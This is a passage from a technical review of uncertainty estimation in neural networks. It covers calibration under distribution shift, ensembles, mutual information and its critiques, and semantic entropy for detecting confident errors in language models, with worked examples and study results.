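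This advantage disappeared when they corrected the probabilities after training. No special loss then consistently beat plain cross-entropy, so they advise that cross-entropy is enough for anyone who plans to make this correction.

#### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

The corrections included temperature scaling, isotonic regression (which fits a rising step-shaped curve from confidence to accuracy) and energy-based calibration, a newer method that gives each image its own temperature. Energy-based calibration had done better than the other methods on artificially corrupted images. But only its calibration set included photographs of textures unrelated to the task, which gave it an advantage.

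Roschewitz and colleagues compared the methods fairly by giving the older calibrators the same texture photographs as the newer energy-based method, and by testing the newer method without them. They set the target prediction for each texture to an equal probability for every class. Adding textures improved calibration on shifted data across all eight datasets. The choice of calibrator did not matter, and plain temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as the energy-based method. Making textures about 10 per cent of the calibration set worked well for most datasets and methods.

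It may seem odd that pictures of textures should help with mammograms. The two-class example suggests how they could. Take the 1,000 familiar predictions, with their confidence of 0.95, and add 100 textures to which the network also gives 0.95. The target for each texture is 50-50, so the best common confidence for the 1,100 images is

$$\frac{950+50}{1{,}100}=0.909$$

The fitted temperature rises from 1 to about 1.28. The ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.21 on the shifted data, where accuracy is 0.70, but rises from zero to 0.04 on the familiar data.

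In this example the textures make the network less confident about everything, without supplying any information about the shift. This helps when the shift would have made the network overconfident. It fits a trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues saw on five of the eight datasets, where better calibration on shifted images tended to come with worse calibration on familiar ones.

They also tried density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature according to how far an image lies from the training images in the network's hidden layers. This adjustment should give some information about the individual image. The method improved calibration considerably on the mammograms, worsened it for some calibrators on the tissue slides, and had little effect on several other datasets.

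#### Foundation models and ensembles

Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated on shifted data than those trained from scratch, whichever correction was applied. Roschewitz and colleagues found that size did not explain this. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a network of the same architecture did much better when pretrained. One possible reason is that the very broad pretraining data already include pictures like the shifted ones, such as sketches or clip art, so the shift is smaller for a pretrained model. The fine-tuned classifiers still benefited from a correction after training.

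Ensembles of three classifiers were better calibrated on shifted data than their members, whichever correction they used. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than applying it after averaging, but the reverse order often gave a lower ECE on familiar data.

The arithmetic of averaging probably explains much of this. If four networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and a fifth gives "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.9, the average for "cat" is 0.74, although every network was 0.9 confident in its own answer. Averaging never raises confidence above the networks' mean confidence, and it usually makes the answers more accurate. An ensemble of calibrated networks therefore tends to be underconfident on familiar data, so its accuracy can fall somewhat before it becomes overconfident. Correcting the underconfidence after averaging removes that margin.

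The textures had been the best remedy for single networks, but they often made ensembles worse, especially on familiar data. This may be because averaging had already lowered the confidence enough and the textures lowered it further, though Roschewitz and colleagues do not test that explanation. They recommend fine-tuning several foundation models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each, and then averaging them, without textures. If only one network is practical, they recommend a foundation model and temperature scaling with textures.

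### What artificial corruptions can show

With artificial corruptions, the experimenter knows exactly what has changed. The original and corrupted images show the same object, so a drop in accuracy must come from the corruption. The experimenter can also increase one kind of corruption in steps and see when calibration fails, which is impossible when comparing two hospitals that differ in scanner, patients and staining at once.

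A drawback of testing on corrupted images is that the list of corruptions is arbitrary. The medians in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark weight all 80 corrupted test sets equally, but a camera on a foggy coast may encounter one kind of corruption every week and most of the others never. Corrupting images also doesn't simulate other changes in the data, such as a different subtype of animal or a change in how many patients have a disease. A hospital therefore cannot use an ECE measured on corrupted images to predict its own ECE next year.

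The broad conclusions have carried over better than the numbers. In both the 2019 and the 2025 experiments, ensembles improved calibration, and ordinary temperature scaling was not enough for single networks. The finer rankings are less reliable. Density-aware calibration combined with the energy-based method had given the best results on corrupted images, but density-aware calibration had mixed effects on realistic shifts. The energy-based method also lost its lead, though the textures make this result harder to interpret. Part of the original lead came from giving one method extra data, which would have made the comparison just as unfair on natural images.

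Gillis and Trappenberg recommend using several measures and testing under shift, because calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of what happens afterwards.

### Do entropy and mutual information rise with the errors?

ECE needs labels, which are usually missing when a network is in use. Mutual information can be computed without labels, so it would be useful here if it rose whenever a network became overconfident.

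A small experiment suggests it may do the reverse. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) trained two networks to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes and ran each with 50 dropout passes, as reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (a different paper from the Earth-observation benchmark of the same name). Averaged over five training runs, the larger network, a version of VGG16, was right 92 per cent of the time and the smaller, GoogLeNet, 87 per cent.

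VGG16 was more overconfident than GoogLeNet. Averaging over dropout passes barely reduced VGG16's ECE, from 5.66 to 5.61 per cent, while GoogLeNet's fell from 2.82 to 1.37 per cent. Yet VGG16 had lower entropy and mutual information, because its passes hardly differed. Someone who compared the networks by mutual information alone would have trusted VGG16 more, despite its worse calibration.

Some of that trust would have been justified, since VGG16 made fewer mistakes. The networks also differ in size and design, and Ruijs and colleagues did not test them on shifted data. But the experiment shows that a network can have both low mutual information and poor calibration even on familiar data.

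Under a shift, disagreement can rise sharply or hardly at all. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, trained networks to predict numbers from tables of data. They created a shift by moving the examples with the highest or lowest values of two important features from the training set to the test set. They measured disagreement by the variance between the networks' predictions, which is the counterpart of mutual information in classification. For a deep ensemble, this variance rose from 0.001 to 0.386 on the California dataset, but only from 0.000 to 0.001 on the Diabetes dataset. A score that barely changes could mean either that the shift was harmless or that the ensemble failed to detect it.

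Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, looked more closely at what makes disagreement rise in image classifiers. They split an ensemble's uncertainty in the same way as the entropy formula does, but with squared probabilities in place of logarithms:

$$\underbrace{1-\sum_c \bar p_c^{\,2}}_{\text{ensemble uncertainty}}=\text{disagreement}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\Bigl(1-\sum_c \bigl(p_c^{(m)}\bigr)^2\Bigr)}_{\text{average uncertainty of the members}}$$

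Disagreement among ensemble members was higher on shifted images, but the members' individual predictions were also more uncertain. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with equally uncertain individual predictions, the average disagreement was almost the same. This held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet.

This matters for confident errors because people hope that networks will start to disagree on unfamiliar images even while each remains confident. If disagreement depends on the members' own confidence in the same way before and after a shift, then a shift that leaves each network's confidence at 0.95 should barely change the average disagreement. The result concerns averages, so the networks may still disagree strongly on some individual images. It may also not hold for other tasks. In the California data, the average variance that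 the networks predicted only tripled, from 0.010 to 0.031, while the variance between their predictions grew several hundredfold.

### Can one larger network match an ensemble?

Abe and colleagues also suggest that if disagreement among an ensemble's members adds so little of its own, ensembles may do well under shift simply because they are better classifiers. A single larger network that is equally good might then do just as well.

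One study compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single, wider network. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, both had a Brier score of about 0.084. On CIFAR-10.1, a new set of images collected and labelled by the same procedure, both scored about 0.210. The two methods also tended to help with the same images. Across images, the ensemble's improvement over one ResNet-18 had a correlation with the wider network's improvement of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

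They then asked whether ensembles do better under shift than their performance on familiar data would predict. They plotted performance on shifted data against performance on familiar data for large collections of single networks, including 137 trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. The accuracy of ensembles followed the same trend as that of single networks, and ensembles had no advantage in Brier score or log loss either. Ensembles that mixed different architectures also followed the trend, as did dropout. ECE was unsuitable for such a plot because a single network's ECE on familiar data correlated little with its ECE on shifted data. On a related measure that did correlate, ensembles again had no advantage.

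An experiment by Ovadia and colleagues seems to contradict this. They suspected that their ensembles did better only because they were bigger, so they doubled the number of filters in their single CIFAR-10 networks. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals on moderately or severely corrupted images.

The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Ovadia and colleagues show that making a network bigger does not automatically bring the benefits of an ensemble. Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that already matched the ensemble on familiar images, and found that it still matched after a shift. They concede that such a network is not always easy to train, and they consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a model. Roschewitz and colleagues found that larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated,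 which also suggests that size alone is a poor substitute for an ensemble. But they compared each ensemble with its own members, not with a single network of equal performance, so their results do not settle the dispute.

Abe and colleagues argued that ensemble members should not be interpreted as draws from a Bayesian posterior, since such draws should disagree more on shifted data. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles do average exactly over a posterior, if the data determine the prior. Even if this is correct, users cannot infer from it whether an ensemble will be better calibrated after a shift than an equally accurate single network.

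That choice may depend on how much computation each method needs. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods that use the same amount. In the 2019 benchmark, the ensembles of ten had ten times the training of the single networks in the same table, so the table doesn't show how well one network would have done with as much computation as an ensemble.

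## Does mutual information tell more than entropy?

The entropy of an averaged prediction is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information. Using mutual information as the score therefore discards the expected entropy, and whether this helps depends on what the score is for.

Suppose a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7, and five networks all give each label a probability of one half, so the entropy is high and the mutual information is zero. Someone looking for likely mistakes wants this digit flagged, because any answer will be wrong about half the time. It is a poor candidate for someone looking for out-of-distribution inputs, because it is an ordinary digit written badly, and for someone choosing examples to label, because the networks have already learned that such shapes are ambiguous. On this reasoning, entropy should be better at finding errors and mutual information better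 at the other two tasks, but the experiments only partly support this.

### Finding errors and unfamiliar inputs

*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) starts from the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true model. The true model is unknown, so the paper replaces it with a single network, the average of the sampled networks, or each sampled network in turn. The model that makes the prediction can also be a single network, the average, or a network drawn at random. The cross-entropy for each of the nine combinations splits into an entropy and a KL divergence, and mutual information is one of these divergences.

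One combination compares the averaged prediction with each network in turn:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl(-\sum_c \bar p_c\log p_c^{(m)}\Bigr)=H(\bar p)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\bar p\,\|\,p^{(m)}\bigr)$$

The last term resembles mutual information, but the two distributions inside the KL divergence are swapped, and it has no upper limit. If five networks all give 50-50, the whole score is 0.693, the same as the entropy. If three networks give "cat" 0.99 and two give "dog" 0.99, the entropy of the average is 0.674, but the whole score is 2.22. The score keeps the expected entropy and gives extra weight to disagreement between the networks.

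Schweighofer and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers and a reduced version of ImageNet. They obtained sets of ten networks from deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the last-layer weights of a trained network. The table gives the measures with the highest AUROC, averaged over the datasets.

| Task | Deep ensemble | Dropout | Laplace approximation |
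|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of a single network | That network's mean KL divergence from the sampled networks | Its cross-entropy with the average | Its mean cross-entropy with the sampled networks |
| Errors of the averaged prediction | The average's mean cross-entropy with the sampled networks | The single network's cross-entropy with the average | The single network's mean cross-entropy with the sampled networks |
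| Unfamiliar images | Entropy of the average, and its mean cross-entropy with the sampled networks | The same two | All the cross-entropies and their entropy parts, about equally |

The table does not include mutual information. With deep ensembles, the best measure for finding errors was based on whichever model made the prediction. With dropout and the Laplace approximation, measures based on the single network always did best. Schweighofer and colleagues suspect that these two methods produced poor samples on some datasets, which made the averages unreliable. The individual networks they sampled were less accurate than the original network.

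Entropies detected unfamiliar images much better than the divergences did, which contradicts the reasoning about the ambiguous digit. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that these datasets contain little noise. If few familiar images are ambiguous, expected entropy rarely causes false alarms, and discarding it only loses information. Mutual information would presumably do better where ambiguity is common, as in mammograms on which doctors disagree, but Schweighofer and colleagues did not test this.

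However, the divergences outperformed the other measures when dropout networks trained on the reduced ImageNet had to detect CIFAR images. They were also much better at detecting mild artificial corruption of CIFAR-10 images, although this advantage vanished as the corruption became severe.

### Choosing examples to label

The case for mutual information is strongest in active learning, because Houlsby and colleagues derived it as a measure of how much one new label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

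Schweighofer and colleagues tested their measures as rules for selecting images of handwritten digits and clothing, using a small network with deep ensembles and dropout. They concluded that a good rule must faithfully capture the mutual information between the label and the weights, and that being the epistemic part of one of their combinations was not enough to make a measure work well.

A two-class example shows why giving more weight to disagreement need not help here. For the three-to-two split between nearly certain networks, the mean KL divergence between pairs of networks is 2.16 nats. A label with two possible values can provide at most 0.693 nats of information, so this divergence cannot be the amount of information gained from the label. The mutual information is 0.618 nats, which is within that limit. But this calculation assumes that the sampled networks represent what the training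 data leave undecided. The digit and clothing datasets are also easy, so the experiment adds less support than the derivation does.

### Distributions and sets of distributions

Mutual information is computed from a second-order distribution, meaning a probability distribution over predictive distributions, and in practice each sampled network's prediction gets equal weight. An alternative is to keep only the range of probabilities that the networks give each class. If their probabilities for "cat" run from 0.6 to 0.9, every distribution within that range counts as plausible, without any weights. The set of distributions within the ranges for all classes is called a credal set. Its supporters argue that it expresses a lack of knowledge better than a second-order distribution does, because it doesn't require saying how likely each candidate is.

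Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared three distribution-based measures of epistemic uncertainty with three set-based ones on the same networks' predictions. The distribution-based measures were mutual information, the variance of each class probability, and a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions lie from the best-placed central prediction. The set-based measures, computed on credal sets, were the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, the generalised Hartley measure, and maximum mean imprecision. With two classes, the last two reduce to the width of the probability interval.

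In the next table, each network gives either "cat" or "dog" a probability of 0.99. The variance is summed over both classes, and the Wasserstein distance is the mean distance per network.

| Measure | All "cat" | 3 "cat", 2 "dog" | 4 "cat", 1 "dog" | 49 "cat", 1 "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 0.056 | 0.674 | 0.509 | 0.133 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.077 |
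| Variance | 0 | 0.461 | 0.307 | 0.038 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.392 | 0.196 | 0.020 |
| Entropy difference | 0 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Width of the interval | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The set-based scores depend only on the most extreme predictions, so one network that disagrees with the other 49 raises them as much as an even split would. Unlike mutual information, these scores can be high even when the averaged prediction is confident. A credal set could therefore expose a confident error that 49 of the 50 networks share. However, the scores would be just as high if those 49 networks were right, and larger ensembles are more likely to contain a network that disagrees.

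Wang and colleagues obtained predictions in six ways, including deep ensembles of five networks, dropout, and three cheaper kinds of ensemble, with ten runs of each. One task was selective prediction, in which the system sends its most uncertain inputs to an expert and answers the rest. The score is the average accuracy on the answered inputs as the share sent to the expert varies. The other was detecting unfamiliar images. These are some of the averages:

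| Measure | Selective prediction, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers | AUROC, ships against ships from other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.869 |
| Variance | 0.982 | 0.769 | 0.866 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.882 |
| Entropy difference | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.852 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.886 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.877 |

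The measures performed about equally in selective prediction. Most answers on CIFAR-10 were right, and all the measures used the same networks. The generalised Hartley measure was usually best at detecting unfamiliar images, but another set-based measure, the entropy difference, had the lowest AUROC on the ships. The choice of formula therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between distributions and sets. The Hartley measure is impractical with many classes because it requires a calculation for every group of classes. There are 1,024 groups for ten classes and about $10^{301}$ for 1,000.

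Wang and colleagues found that some measures of disagreement work better than mutual information. They did not compare these measures with the entropy of the averaged prediction, so their results don't show whether any of them works better than entropy.

### Do the two parts measure different things?

If expected entropy measured only ambiguity and mutual information measured only missing knowledge, an image could easily be high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They implemented 19 uncertainty methods, tuned each one and repeated the training with five random seeds. Twelve of the methods produce several predictions per image, or a distribution over predictions, so their uncertainty can be split into expected entropy and mutual information.

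For each of the twelve methods, Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the test images once by each part. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method and as high as 0.99 for some. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet's training set, so networks also learn less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used images labelled by several people and took the entropy of those labels as the true ambiguity. They put the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 at most, so the rest must come from the methods and formulas. The correlation helps explain why expected entropy can detect unfamiliar images, and it is consistent with Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement adds little once one knows how uncertain the individual networks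 are.

Expected entropy and mutual information can be highly correlated over a whole test set and still disagree on some images. The networks trained on coloured digits, for example, had almost no expected entropy and nearly the maximum mutual information on some uncoloured zeros. A few such images among thousands would barely change a rank correlation, but mutual information is most useful on these images.

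Mucsányi and colleagues did find that the uncertainty of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score were nearly independent, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's representation in the network's hidden layers lies from those of the training classes. It was the best of the methods at detecting mildly corrupted images and was unrelated to the disagreement between human labellers. However, they had fitted it to corruptions of that same severity, and its lead disappeared at the next level of severity. It was also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images.

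Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found the same mixing by varying the amount of training data. As they enlarged the training set from 1 to 100 per cent of the available images, expected entropy fell in three of four experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The ambiguity of a test image does not depend on how many images the network was trained on, so some of the expected entropy at the start came from the network's ignorance.

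The split also depended on how they obtained the networks. When they showed irregular polygons to networks trained on rectangles, both parts rose with a deep ensemble, but almost only mutual information rose with the Laplace approximation. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) reports an extreme case with Flipout, a Bayesian method that samples random changes to the weights. For the five photographs of faces whose emotions had divided human labellers most, all of Flipout's uncertainty was classed as ambiguity and none as missing knowledge, though Flipout was the least accurate method compared.

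### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues also object to the formula itself. They list six properties, or axioms, that measures of uncertainty should have when a learner holds a second-order distribution:

- No measure is ever negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is sure of one predictive distribution.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when all predictive distributions are equally plausible.
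- Spreading the plausible distributions further apart, without moving their average, does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty.
- Moving the average towards equal class probabilities, without changing the spread, does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty.
- Moving the plausible distributions without changing their spread leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

Their main objection concerns the third property. Suppose that a learner knows nothing about the probability $\theta$ that a photograph shows a cat, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The averaged prediction is 50-50, with an entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.693. The expected entropy is

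$$\int_0^1\bigl[-\theta\log\theta-(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)\bigr]\,d\theta=\frac14+\frac14=\frac12$$

and so the mutual information is $0.693-0.5=0.193$ nats. Now suppose that the learner has ruled out everything except $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$, and considers them equally plausible. The average is still 50-50, but the expected entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 0.693. The learner in the second case knows more, since it knows that the answer is not random, but its epistemic uncertainty is more than three times as high.

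Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. The numbers do suit Houlsby and colleagues' purpose. In the second case, a single label settles which value of $\theta$ is true. In the first, a label makes some values more plausible but leaves much undecided. The calculation therefore supports using mutual information to choose which inputs to label, but not presenting it as the amount a model does not know. Someone who only wants a warning can use the entropy of the average, which is at its maximum in both cases.

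The sixth property also fails. Two learners whose plausible values of $\theta$ are spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.7 and over 0.45 to 0.85 are equally well informed, but their mutual informations are 0.027 and 0.030 nats. The gap is small, and smaller than the one Wimmer and colleagues report.

Their claim that mutual information violates the fourth property appears to be mistaken. If the average does not change, neither does its entropy. Because the entropy curve bends downwards, moving the plausible values apart can only lower the expected entropy, which raises the mutual information. Their example also changes the average, from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not test the property.

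Wimmer and colleagues also question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, the aleatoric part must be zero, even when the model is predicting a fair coin toss. They suggest that the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the randomness of the answer.

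### Can more data remove it?

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data can remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition conflicts with using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down. All the training examples come from place A, where the labels are coin flips unaffected by the switch. At place B, the label is 1 if the switch is up and 0 if it is down. The mutual information between a label at B and the switch is 0.693 nats, and a million more examples from A would not reduce it. The uncertainty is therefore aleatoric according to the definition. But the aleatoric part of the formula is zero, because anyone who knew the switch's position could predict the label with certainty.

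Young accepts that one example from B would remove the uncertainty, making it reducible, but points out that reducibility then depends on which data one can collect. A high epistemic score does not indicate whether one needs more data of the same kind or data from elsewhere. The strict example requires that no training data come from B, but the problem is similar when such data are rare. If one training example in 10,000 comes from B, the uncertainty barely falls until the training set has thousands of examples.

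Young also tested whether an ensemble's estimate of mutual information would be correct. In this version, the label at B matches the switch 90 per cent of the time, so the true mutual information is 0.368 nats. The networks trained on many such problems, each with its own switch. For ensembles of eight, the estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every network learned to predict 50-50 at B, which is the best prediction given examples only from A. The ensemble's entropy is still high, so a user would get a warning. But the formula counts the uncertainty as randomness, which would wrongly suggest that more data could not help.

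Disagreement can also be too high. For linear models with more weights than training examples, Young shows that the variance of an ensemble's predictions grows with the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty, even though the data are the same.

### Variance and the choice of loss

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that the search for axioms starts in the wrong place. In their view, one first chooses a loss, and the measures of uncertainty follow from it. They draw an answer from the networks' own predictions and ask how badly the true distribution $p^*$ would have predicted that answer. With log loss, the average is

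$$-\sum_c\bar p_c\log p^*_c=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p^*)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{expected entropy}}$$

With squared loss and two classes, where $p_m$ is network $m$'s probability for "cat", $\bar p$ is the average of these and $p^*$ is the true probability, the same steps give

$$\underbrace{(\bar p-p^*)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{counterpart of expected entropy}}$$

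Mutual information and variance then measure the same thing under different losses. The choice of measure also depends on which model will make the prediction. If it is one network picked from the ensemble, disagreement between the networks is uncertainty about the pick, but if it is the ensemble's average, Alamri and colleagues count the same disagreement as part of the average's entropy. This fits the finding that the best measure for a deep ensemble depended on whether a single network or the average made the prediction.

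The argument explains why the measures differ, but it does not resolve the objection about ignorance. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) argue for variance partly on the grounds that it avoids the violations Wimmer and colleagues found. It does avoid one of them, because shifting a distribution without changing its shape leaves the variance the same. But the variance is 1/12 when every value of $\theta$ is equally plausible and 1/4 when only 0 and 1 are plausible, so apparent ignorance again gets the lower score.

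The even split scores higher than ignorance under every loss in this family. Each variance term equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions, using a concave version of entropy that matches the loss. The average prediction is 50-50 in both cases, but the average entropy is lowest for the even split, where every prediction is certain. Anyone who thinks ignorance should score highest therefore needs a different measure. The width of a credal set comes closer, since it is 1 in both cases.

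Grünefeld and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the variance from a single network. They measure how sharply a class probability responds to small changes in the weights, and square the result. With two classes, this sensitivity is $p(1-p)$ times the sensitivity of the logit gap. If the logit gap is equally sensitive in both cases, the squared score is about 640 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5, so a confident error would usually receive a low score too.

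Variance is also the standard choice for networks that predict numbers. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori use networks that each output a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and they split the total variance into

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If five networks all predict 10 with a variance of 0.01 and the right answer is 20, the epistemic variance is zero and the total variance is 0.01.

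None of these measures can flag a confident error that every network shares. When all the networks make the same prediction, the variance, the distance from the centre and the width of the credal set are all zero. If every network gives a photograph of a dog a 0.99 probability of being a cat, the squared-loss decomposition totals 0.99, of which 0.9801 is bias. Jiménez and colleagues argued that bias cannot be estimated by comparing networks.

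## What does it show when a language model repeats its answer?

Most people who use a language model have only one model, so instead of comparing networks they ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. Variation is harder to measure in free text than in class labels, because "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. A program that counted distinct strings would report a lot of uncertainty even when the model had only varied its wording.

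### Counting meanings instead of strings

Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping the answers by meaning before it computes the entropy:

1. Sample $n$ answers to the same question.
2. Use a second, smaller network to judge whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so these two stay apart.
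3. Work out the share $p(C_k)$ of the answers that falls into each group $C_k$.
4. Put the shares into the entropy formula:

$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{k} p(C_k)\log p(C_k)$$

Suppose that ten answers to a question about Australia's capital split into six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the corresponding values of −p ln p are 0.3065, 0.3612 and 0.2303, so the semantic entropy is 0.898 nats. If all ten answers name the same city, there is one group with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is zero whether that city is Canberra, the correct answer, or Sydney.

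If the model's token probabilities are available, they can replace the plain counts. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that weights each sampled answer by its probability. If the six Canberra answers have a probability of 0.05 each, the three Sydney answers 0.03 each and the Melbourne answer 0.01, the shares become 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025, and the entropy falls to 0.644. Count-based and probability-weighted scores are therefore not comparable, although both are zero when all the answers fall into one group.

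The result also depends on the grouping. If the entailment network classifies two phrasings of the same answer as different, it splits one group into two and the entropy is too high. If it puts two different dates in one group, the entropy doesn't reflect the disagreement between them.

Even with perfect grouping, ten identical answers give only a rough estimate of the model's own distribution. If the model gives all other answers a combined probability of $q$, the chance that ten samples miss them is $(1-q)^{10}$, which stays above 5 per cent until $q$ reaches about 0.26. Ten matching answers therefore show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the other answers have a combined probability of at most about 26 per cent. This limit is 45 per cent for five matching answers and 3 per cent for a hundred.

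### What semantic entropy was meant to detect

Farquhar and colleagues made the case for the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their claim was narrower than the title suggests. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) point out that Farquhar's team targeted errors they called confabulations and treated confidently wrong answers as a separate phenomenon. This restriction is sensible because the score rises only when the answers vary in meaning.

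The word "confabulation" has since acquired a second, almost opposite meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a wrong answer that the model gives without hedging, however the question is worded. A model that answers "Sydney" to every rewording of a question is confabulating in this sense, although Farquhar and colleagues set this kind of error aside.

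Some errors fit both definitions. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, and Kim and colleagues would also call these confabulations if no rewording of the question produced the right date or an expression of doubt. A claim that a method detects confabulations is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which definition is meant.

### How often are unanimous answers wrong?

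Ma and colleagues state that in some datasets nearly half of the questions with unanimous answers had wrong ones. They tested two models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on TriviaQA, a collection of English trivia questions, and on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. Their results for the questions where all the sampled answers shared one meaning imply these error rates:

| Model | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
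|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% |

"Nearly half" applies to one of the four cases. The figures for the other three are still too high to treat zero entropy as a sign that an answer is safe.

Such differences arise partly because agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer on easy questions than on hard ones. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time on 80 per cent of the questions it gets right and on 30 per cent of those it gets wrong. On an easy set, where it gets 60 per cent of the questions right, 20 per cent of its unanimous answers are wrong. On a hard set, where it gets 20 per cent right, 60 per cent of them are wrong. A user who sees ten matching answers therefore cannot tell how likely they are to be right without knowing how often the model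 is right about questions of that kind.

### Errors on questions that a model can answer

A model can repeat a wrong answer even when it is able to answer the question correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors of this kind. They selected questions that a model consistently got right when asked plainly, then asked them again in one of two other settings. One was a message from a child who needs help with a school project. The other was a story, containing a few deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test.

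Some of the answers were now wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the difference in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a set with equal numbers of each. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers were on the certain side of the threshold.

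The threshold for calling an error "certain" can be low. For Mistral-7B it was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20 per cent of the errors exceeded it. At 0.5, ten sampled answers would all begin with the same token only about once in a thousand times. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral was more worrying, because about 20 per cent of its errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. At 0.9, ten samples would all begin with the same token 35 per cent of the time.

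In *HACK*, a follow-up with more natural prompts, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly six times out of six. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters met this standard on about 66 per cent of the TriviaQA questions and 31 per cent of those in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to fewer than 6 per cent.

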